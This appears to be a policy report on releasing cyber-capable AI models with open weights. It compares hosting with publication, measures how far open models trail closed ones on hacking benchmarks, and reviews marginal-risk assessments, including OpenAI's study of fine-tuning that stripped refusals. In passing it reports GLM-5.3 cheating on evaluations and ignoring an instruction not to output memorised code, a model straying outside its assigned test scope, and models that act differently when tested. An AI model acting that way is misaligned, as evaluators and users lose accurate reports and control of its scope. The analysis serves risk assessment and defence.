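Defenders may gain the most, because they can use a strong model before attackers have it. Anthropic tried this in April by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to its Project Glasswing partners. Fasano and colleagues report that those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached malicious users. They consider GLM-5.3 comparable, so the head start lasted more than four months. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, and the figure counts vulnerabilities found, not those repaired.

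Of the 2,436 vulnerabilities in Z.ai's disclosure ledger, only 53 were public when the company announced GLM-5.3. It was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and two weeks is very little time for them to confirm a report, write a repair, test it and get users to install it. Once the weights were out, anyone could use GLM-5.3 to search the same projects and perhaps find some of the same flaws before the repairs were ready.

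The best length for a delay therefore depends on its purpose. Two weeks may be enough to retrain a filter, while repairing thousands of flaws takes months. A longer delay also keeps the model from defenders who need a private one, and it stops helping once another developer publishes an equally capable model. Z.ai could not control when Moonshot or DeepSeek would release something similar to GLM-5.3.

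### A two-period example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the ability to withdraw a model is worth and what that value depends on. A developer can publish a model's weights or keep it hosted, and considers the next two half-years. Open release brings benefits of 10 per half-year. Hosting brings 8, because filters block some defenders and others can't send their evidence to a provider. With probability *p*, the model also causes harm of 150 in every half-year that people can use it. If the model is hosted, the developer notices the harm at the end of the first half-year and withdraws the model. If the weights are published, they stay in use.

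Open release is worth

2 × 10 − *p* × 2 × 150 = 20 − 300*p*.

The hosted model is worth 8 − 150*p* in the first period. In the second it brings 8 if it was harmless and nothing if it was withdrawn, which averages 8 × (1 − *p*). The total is

8 − 150*p* + 8 − 8*p* = 16 − 158*p*.

The two are equal when 142*p* = 4, so hosting is better once *p* exceeds about 2.8%. At 1%, open release is better, by 17 to about 14.4, and at 5% hosting is better, by 8.1 to 5. Hosting works like insurance because the developer gives up 4 for certain in order to save 142 if the model proves harmful and is withdrawn. The 142 is the second period's harm minus the benefit lost by withdrawing the model.

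This generously assumes that the host always notices the harm and that misusers have nowhere else to go. It also assumes that the host never withdraws a harmless model. The table relaxes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Hosting is better once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Host notices the harm half the time | 5.6% |
| Host notices the harm one time in five | 14% |
| Host wrongly withdraws one harmless model in ten | 3.4% |
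| Half the second-period harm continues on another open model | 6.0% |
| All the second-period harm continues on another open model | Never |

The ability to withdraw a model is seldom useful if the host seldom notices harm, and nobody knows what share of misuse real hosts miss. Mistaken withdrawals matter less in the example, even at one in ten, because the loss from going one period without a harmless model is only 8. However, that figure is an average, and defenders who are in the middle of an incident when the model is withdrawn may lose far more.

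The result depends most on whether misusers have another open model to switch to. If they can switch to an equally good one as soon as the host acts, withdrawal ends the benefits and prevents no misuse. UK AISI estimated in 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so with half-year periods a substitute could well arrive during the second period. If a model is already behind the best open ones, the substitute exists from the start and hosting protects nobody. A developer should be careful with this reasoning, though, because the substitute exists only if another developer publishes one, perhaps after reasoning the same way.

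The same calculation also covers staged release, in which the developer hosts the model for the first period and publishes the weights only if no harm appears. Staged release is worth 8 − 150*p* + 10 × (1 − *p*), or 18 − 160*p*. It beats immediate publication once *p* exceeds about 1.4%, and it beats permanent hosting at any value of *p* below 100%.

The example makes delay look better than it is, because it assumes that one period of hosting reveals all the harm the model could ever do. A real trial shows only how the filtered model behaves, and people can alter the published one. If the trial detected only one harmful model in five, *p* would have to exceed about 7% for the delay to be worthwhile. The example also stops after two periods. A host that missed the harm in the first could still notice it in the third or fourth and withdraw the model, but a developer that had published the weights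 could not withdraw them.

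## How far open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks

Withdrawing a hosted model prevents little harm if misusers can switch to an equally good open-weight one. How much a provider's controls help therefore depends partly on the capability lag, the time open models take to match closed ones. In most measurements from 2026, the best open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The lag varies with the kind of test and with which closed models are included in the comparison.

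### Three kinds of test

Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, such as taking a program apart, breaking a weak cipher or finding a flaw in a website. UK AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. It rates 18 as solvable by a technical person with little security experience, 25 as needing one to three years in the field, 19 as needing three to ten years, and 8 as needing more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. CAISI's equivalent is CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult hacking-contest problems.

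Exploit-development benchmarks give a model a known flaw and measure how far it gets in turning the flaw into an attack. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and can reach up to 16 milestones. These range from triggering the flaw to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the percentage of milestones reached, so a model can score fairly well without finishing an exploit.

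A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from failures. Hacking-contest problems test little of this, and *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also criticises them for being unrealistic and largely ignoring defenders' monitoring.

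### What a lag in months means

UK AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. On narrow tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in early February, so the lag was four months.

CAISI combines several benchmarks using a method from human exams. It assumes that every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability

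*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time after gaining 400 points. To show how quickly ability rises, CAISI fits a straight line through the best American models since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If that line rose 50 points a month, an open model 200 points below it would be four months behind.

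A lag of a given number of months means a larger gap in ability when models improve faster, so the lag can shrink while the gap grows. UK AISI also measures time horizons, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At the slower pace, the best model's time horizon is 2.4 times that of a model ten months behind. At the faster pace, it is 2.8 times that of a model only seven months behind.

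The lag is also shortest when a new open model comes out, and it grows until a better one appears. If that takes three months, a four-month lag becomes seven months. The lag measures how long ago closed models had the ability that open models have now, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed models.

### From 2025 to July 2026

In 2025, open models trailed closed ones even on fairly simple tests. CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems, and they scored 40% and 74% respectively, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. In UK AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September that year were six to ten months behind closed ones.

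Closed models then improved sharply in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts, and also finished a range simulating an industrial control system in 3 of 10. Help Net Security reported that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

UK AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models in July. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

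The open models did worse on the range. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the strongest even then. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it used only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task.

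Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) supports the second explanation. Irregular found GLM-5.2 about as technically skilled as Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on self-contained tasks. But the model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, where the three closed models did better from start to finish. It often completed the opening stages but then failed to build on them. This weakness would matter less to someone who breaks a job into parts and checks each result than to someone who wants the model to work alone.

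CAISI found the same four-month lag that UK AISI had found on narrow tasks, judging GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 was far behind the strongest closed models of the day. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview, and solved 39.3% of CTF-Archive problems, against 65.6% for Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. The two findings are compatible because GLM-5.2 matched the February frontier four months later, and the frontier had jumped unusually far in April.

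### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. A week after the release, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the cyber range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the range in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

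The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 24%, up from the 21.4% that CAISI had published two weeks earlier. The institutes did not explain the change. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the new figure as 24.4%. Z.ai's own launch figures for GLM-5.3 also put GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. CAISI used its own rebuilt version of the benchmark for its July report, so the later figure may have come from different software or settings, but this is a guess. Chance alone is an unlikely reason, because CAISI's stated error was 0.9 points. The change doesn't affect the ranking, but 24% is the better figure for comparing the two open models because it was published alongside Kimi K3's. Using 21.4% would widen Kimi K3's lead from 8 points to 11.

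The table shows ExploitBench scores from CAISI, the joint assessment and Z.ai's August launch of GLM-5.3. The scores come from separate runs of the benchmark, so differences of a few points between sources mean little.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |
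| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Strongest American models, July 2026 (average) | Closed | 76.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the best American models at finding flaws. According to eWeek, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores may be this close because the remaining tasks are too hard for all three models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the same problem in the spring, when Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits but scores on many benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show much of the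 difference. On ExploitBench, where scores were further from the maximum, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by almost 24 points.

Independent testers broadly confirmed GLM-5.3's gain over GLM-5.2. In its September 17 assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier, Kumari reports. Epoch AI found a similar lag in general ability, with the best open models trailing by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of many kinds of benchmark.

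Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 counted only complete exploits. In 410 attempts each on ExploitBench, apparently ten per flaw, GLM-5.3 produced 50 (12%) and Mythos Preview 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, so the result fits CAISI's estimate of a lag of about four months. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

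Anthropic also had security researchers work with the models. One got a working exploit for previously unknown flaws by spending less than an hour of their own time while GLM-5.3 worked for about a day. With the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, a researcher used 20 minutes and $20.40 of computing to build an exploit from public information about known flaws. Anthropic chose these individual successes, so they show what an expert can get from the models but not how often.

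GLM-5.3 improved on long attacks too, but less convincingly. Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. GLM-5.2 had completed none of the company's scenarios, and Irregular had never recorded a stronger result than GLM-5.3's for an open model. Among closed models, the company first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 entered the same stage eight months after GPT-5.2, the lag on long attacks is probably longer than four months. But Irregular didn't estimate the lag, and 13 scenarios are too few for a precise estimate.

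### November and December 2026

The gaps were smaller in two November tests. The testing company Vals built two simulated corporate networks, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays the results from a WIRED report. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model with restricted access, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to get through one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. One attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

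In the other test, an open model came first. The Israeli company A Security built new web applications with 14 planted flaws each and had several models search them using its own system of four agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of the 14 flaws (93%) in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 12 (86%) per run, and the other closed models did worse. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and included GPT-5.6 Sol. A Security didn't test Anthropic's models, so the result doesn't establish that open models have overtaken the closed frontier. It does suggest that a good open model inside a purpose-built system is now enough to find ordinary flaws in web applications.

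On December 1, UK AISI published results showing another advance by closed models, this time on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted route through the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168.

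The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would have been easy to miss on narrow tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94% on the company's self-contained tests of attacks on networks. OpenAI released the two models within a few months of each other, so a lag of a few months can separate a model that always fails a task from one that always succeeds.

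Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, estimates the lag at four to six months and expects open models with abilities similar to those of the Astra models during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With that lag, open models would reach the level of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and March 2027, and that of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and May. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

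His forecast assumes that open developers will keep repeating the closed models' jumps. In July, UK AISI warned that its results could not show whether open developers would repeat the April jump. GLM-5.3 then did so on ExploitBench within about four months, which makes the assumption more reasonable. There is less evidence for long attacks, which Zero Energy tests. On that test, the first open model to match Astra could easily arrive later in 2027 than a four-to-six-month lag implies.

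### Why the real gap may be wider or narrower

In CAISI's tests and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the closed American models ran with their outer filters switched off. This is the right way to compare capabilities, but ordinary customers can do less with these models because the filters block most offensive work. The September comparison also included American models that only vetted users can access, as Kumari points out, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3.

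The four-month lag therefore measures how far an open model trails the best tools available to a few approved defenders. For someone without approval, such as a criminal or a small security firm awaiting a decision, the strongest model that will do offensive work may already be an open one.

The tests may also understate the closed models' ability, because CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place. In a separate OpenAI test, the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol still refused most advanced requests after its outer filters were removed. If closed models declined benchmark tasks they could have solved, the true gap in ability is wider than the measured one. The effect is probably small on ExploitBench, whose tasks aren't openly malicious.

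On the other hand, UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't adapt its tests to get the most out of them. Someone who has the weights can go further and train the model on the work they want it to do. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai raised the ExploitBench score from 24% to 54% without changing the base model, which gives an idea of how much such training can achieve. Few misusers have Z.ai's staff or computing power, but a government might.

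Price also affects the comparison. A run on "The Last Ones" using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. UK AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, so its comparison doesn't account for these differences. AISI has found elsewhere that raising token limits changes models' measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to advance. An attacker with a fixed budget could run a cheaper model more often. Kimi K3 finishes the range only once in ten attempts, but at that rate ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, slightly better than a single attempt by Mythos Preview.

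This calculation only works in a simulation where failure has no consequences. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, nine failed attempts give the security team nine chances to notice, so defenders hinder an unreliable model more than a reliable one. The ranges therefore probably understate how far open models trail the frontier against a company that monitors its network, though they may be about right for one that doesn't. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access.

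Zero Energy is somewhat more realistic because its machines have automated protection. But no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion, and UK AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended. The simulated company had no cloud services or real users. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as cautioning that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

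Models may also have memorised the code they are tested on. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs whose transcripts were reviewed. In some it supplied an early clue, and in others it supported a finding the model had already made. Comparing the altered code with a remembered original is much easier than spotting a mistake in unfamiliar code. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the memory is in the weights. When Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code, the model repeatedly did so anyway, Help Net Security reported.

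This casts more doubt on the high scores for finding flaws than on the lag, since Irregular has seen closed models do the same and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It could still shorten the measured lag a little, because an open model released months after its closed rival may have trained on newer text, including more discussion of the flaws used in public benchmarks.

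Newly built tests avoid most of this problem. No model could have trained on A Security's applications, and the open models did very well on them, so memory can't account for all of their ability. However, planted flaws in small web applications are much easier than the ones in a browser engine. A Security also found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned task on at least 4.5% of the leads it worked on, compared with under 2.5% for the other models. This would matter little to an attacker, but a defender with permission to test one system could end up testing somebody else's.

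## How risk assessments judge an open-weight release

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to judge how much harm publication would add. Many assessments start from marginal risk, the added harm beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Capability scores alone can't measure this, because a new model adds little risk if attackers can already do the same thing equally well with a free tool.

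### Marginal risk in 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging the marginal risk of one kind of misuse at a time. It adapts the steps from security engineers' threat modeling and applies them to software that finds vulnerabilities automatically.

| Step | Answer for automated flaw-finding in February 2024 |
|---|---|
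| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws in software |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automatic tools, and need only one working flaw |
| Existing defences | Layered security, defenders' use of the same tools, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model |
| Ease of defending | Models can improve defenders' testing tools and help explain malware |
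| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

They judged the marginal risk to be low. For fake sexual images of real people, the same steps led them to the opposite conclusion, because open image models had already caused documented harm and plausible defences were weak. They also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the steps and found six incomplete. Those studies may have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown how much of it came from open models.

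Later events have weakened two of the answers about flaw-finding. Unit 42 has documented an attacker who used DeepSeek's model against hundreds of targets, although he did the successful break-ins by hand. And defenders don't always have the better tools. When Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion into its systems, filters blocked its requests, while the models that had attacked it were running with reduced refusals.

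The US government addressed marginal risk in July 2024, in the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with public weights than with a closed model. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models. And future releases had to increase it beyond what models already in circulation made possible, since a restriction can do little about weights that people already have.

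After reading 332 public comments, the agency concluded that there was not enough evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, measure the lag between closed and open models, and prepare to restrict access if necessary. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report in January 2025, so the report is now mainly of historical interest. But researchers still mostly study models that are already public, a problem the report identified, so evidence that a release was a mistake may only emerge afterwards.

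### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b

A developer can get some of that evidence in advance by treating its own model as a determined misuser would. The best-documented example of this worst-case testing is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, which it published on August 5, 2025. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that these refusal rates describe the model as released, but an attacker can alter it.

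OpenAI judges dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has two main thresholds, "High" and, above it, "Critical". A model with High capability could significantly amplify existing routes to severe harm. The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b fell below High in all three areas the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI then asked whether someone seeking to misuse the model could train it to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

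The team assumed a skilled adversary who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks. The team first rewarded the model for answering requests it had learned to refuse, which brought refusals close to zero without much loss of ability. It then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

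The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from hacking contests, giving it a command line and web access but blocking websites that contained solutions. They used the Cybench puzzles to decide when to stop training, and kept two harder tests for the end: professional-level puzzles and five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

In biology, the team compared gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In cybersecurity, it compared the model only with o3, because OpenAI considered even its best released models to be well below High.

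The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The hacking version did slightly better than the original on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. On the cyber ranges, all the models, including o3, scored zero unless they received hints.

Wallace and colleagues explain that removing refusals gained nothing because the original model had never refused any of the cyber tests. Web access hardly helped, since 74% of the time the model didn't try to browse. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Other attempts to improve the model's performance, such as training it on successful solutions, added no more than four percentage points each.

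The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but they would be hard to hide on a live network.

The biology version was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main tests and worse on the others. It was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests an existing open model scored at or near the level gpt-oss-120b had reached before the extra training.

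According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either subject even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In biology, OpenAI could argue that the model was below its threshold and that it added little to existing open models. In cybersecurity, the team hadn't tested any other open models, so the argument relied on the threshold and the comparison with o3.

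Outsiders can't check where that threshold lies. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. The partly addressed one asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later added that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not share them.

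METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. Under their agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the review. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, though it says this did not change its conclusions.

### What later models have done to the conclusion

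Wallace and colleagues found every model they evaluated to be meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. By a year later, OpenAI had rated a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time. The company judged that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new flaws by itself and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets.

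Open models have advanced too. Kimi K3 finished UK AISI and CAISI's 32-step range in one of ten attempts, less than a year after gpt-oss-120b failed on mostly easy ranges. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Its developer could not repeat OpenAI's argument that even the worst-case version stays below High.

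Newer evidence also weighs against the finding that hacking practice adds little. GLM-5.3's large gain on ExploitBench came from further training alone. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by further training GPT-5.6 Sol in exploit development, is better than the original at turning known flaws into working exploits, though some of that gain may come from refusing less. A likely reason for the change since 2025 is that newer models are better at working through long tasks, so they can make more use of specialist practice.

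If so, a developer that trained a 2026 model on a few hundred contest puzzles could badly underestimate what someone else might do with it. OpenAI's study assumed a well-funded adversary, but METR pointed out that it left out anyone with still more resources, such as a start-up that heavily retrained the model for its own purposes and published the result for others to build on.

### When small steps add up

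If assessors compare each release only with the previous one, they can approve a long series of releases that nobody would have approved as a single step. Suppose a regulator scores the danger of open models in points and allows any release that adds no more than 5. It would allow ten consecutive releases that each add 3 points, even though together they add 30.

| Release | Added by this release | Total added so far | Within the 5-point limit per release? | Within a fixed ceiling of 20? |
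|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 6th | 3 | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| 7th | 3 | 21 | Yes | No |
| 10th | 3 | 30 | Yes | No |

Each of the ten passes the first test, but together they add 30 points. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring anyone's marginal contribution. Wallace and colleagues raise the same problem in their study, and NTIA warned in 2024 that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

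Open weights make the problem worse because the baseline can't fall. If a company withdraws a dangerous hosted model, the next release faces a stricter comparison, but a published model stays available and every later developer can cite it as part of the baseline. The steps may also come from different companies. Two developers released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026, and each could treat the other's releases as part of the existing risk.

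Equal score increases also may not add equal harm. For years, each 3-point rise might make no practical difference, until one gives a model the last skill it needs to complete an attack alone.

But a fixed ceiling can be pointless for the developer who reaches it. If the seventh developer holds its model back, the 18 points already added remain. If a rival then publishes an equally capable model a month later, holding back will have delayed 3 points of danger by a month and deprived users of the benefits. The marginal comparison correctly measures what one company's choice changes, but not the total danger to society, which no single company controls. A ceiling therefore needs to bind most of the developers who could reach it, and a company that adopts one alone mainly sets an example.

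In their framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can compound, and they ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold should move. But they also scale testing to a model's distance from the closed frontier, with lighter checks for models well below it, which reintroduces the moving baseline. When Astra raised the frontier in September, every existing open model fell further behind it without becoming any safer.

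### Which closed model to compare with

A closed model is a misleading baseline if its filters prevent most misuse. OpenAI's choice of o3 as a baseline was reasonable in this respect, because o3 refused only 0.7% of the cyber tests. An attacker could probably get o3's level of help.

The ordinary version of the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of OpenAI's advanced security requests, while the version for the higher tier of vetted users completed nearly all, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* also reports. Comparing open models with the vetted users' version would make almost any of them look harmless, even though attackers can't normally use that version.

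Invented scores show how much the result depends on the baseline. The best closed model scores 80, but filters limit an unapproved user to what a model scoring 20 could do. The best existing open model scores 50, and a new one scores 60. The new model adds nothing compared with the closed model's full ability, but it adds 10 to what an unapproved user can already do with the existing open model. If it were the first capable open model, it would add 40 to what that user could do with the filtered closed model.

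Filters don't hold everyone to the lower figure, though. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with a version of o3 trained not to refuse, which represented an attacker who gets around the filters or splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The accounts that Anthropic has banned for malicious cyber activity suggest that this concern is realistic. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that closed releases are safe without checking how well their defences work. Assessments usually test the closed model only with its filters off, which doesn't measure how well the filters work. A good assessment would also test it with the filters on, against people trying hard to get past them, and report both scores.

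### Tests that go out of date

A test before release can cover only the tools and training methods that exist at the time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the model simple tools, included no previously unknown real-world flaws in its training set, and did not restore the biology text they had filtered out. Someone else can later use the published weights to add better tools, train on such flaws, and restore the missing text.

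Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again after any material change to its training data, training methods, tools or form of release. This works well for a developer's own next version, but other people make most changes to a published model, and the developer may never hear of them. New tests could still be used to warn defenders and inform the next release.

A developer can instead leave a margin. A model whose worst-case version scores 40 would pass a limit of 50, but it should fail if the developer expects better tools and training to add 15 points over the next year. That gain is hard to estimate. OpenAI's additional methods gained at most four points in 2025, while Z.ai's further training gained about 30 on ExploitBench in 2026. The tests and levels of effort differed, but a margin based on the first result would have been far too small for the second. The margin also has to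 cover models that behave differently when they recognise a test, which Tse and colleagues say is increasingly common.

Too large a margin would also block models that never become dangerous. Assessors can easily overlook this drawback when they don't measure what a model does for its legitimate users.

### Benefits that few assessments measure

Kapoor and colleagues say that their six steps are not a complete method for deciding on a release. The steps don't include a way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk, and they leave out what is lost by not publishing. NTIA defined marginal benefits in the same way as marginal risks, but had little evidence to measure either. OpenAI's worst-case study measures only harm. Tse and colleagues list faster incident response among the benefits of open weights, but don't estimate the size of that benefit.

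An assessment could apply the same test to both sides. The benefit to a defender is what the open model adds beyond the best hosted model that the defender could use in time. That may be close to nothing for a large bank that has verified access and is willing to send out its logs. The benefit was large for Hugging Face during its investigation, though the only figure is the company's own estimate of hours saved. CyberDualEval is a more general starting point because it records how often a model succeeds at both safe and risky requests.

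Such measurements wouldn't settle every case, because a prevented break-in leaves little evidence and nobody can count everyone who uses a downloaded model. But developers still try to estimate harm, even though those estimates have the same gap in evidence.

### Counting the loss of monitoring and updates

Most assessments mention that a developer can't monitor or withdraw a published model. Few change their verdict because of it.

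| Assessment | How it treats the loss of monitoring and withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Lists both as features of open models and considers them when comparing defences, without giving them a weight |
| NTIA | Describes both, and looks at future models because nobody can take back past ones |
| Wallace and colleagues | Treats the loss as a reason to test the worst case and to compare with existing models |
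| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Reports ability and whether safeguards blocked attacks, but not this loss |
| Tse and colleagues | Sets lower limits on ability for open models and calls for staged or restricted release at medium risk |

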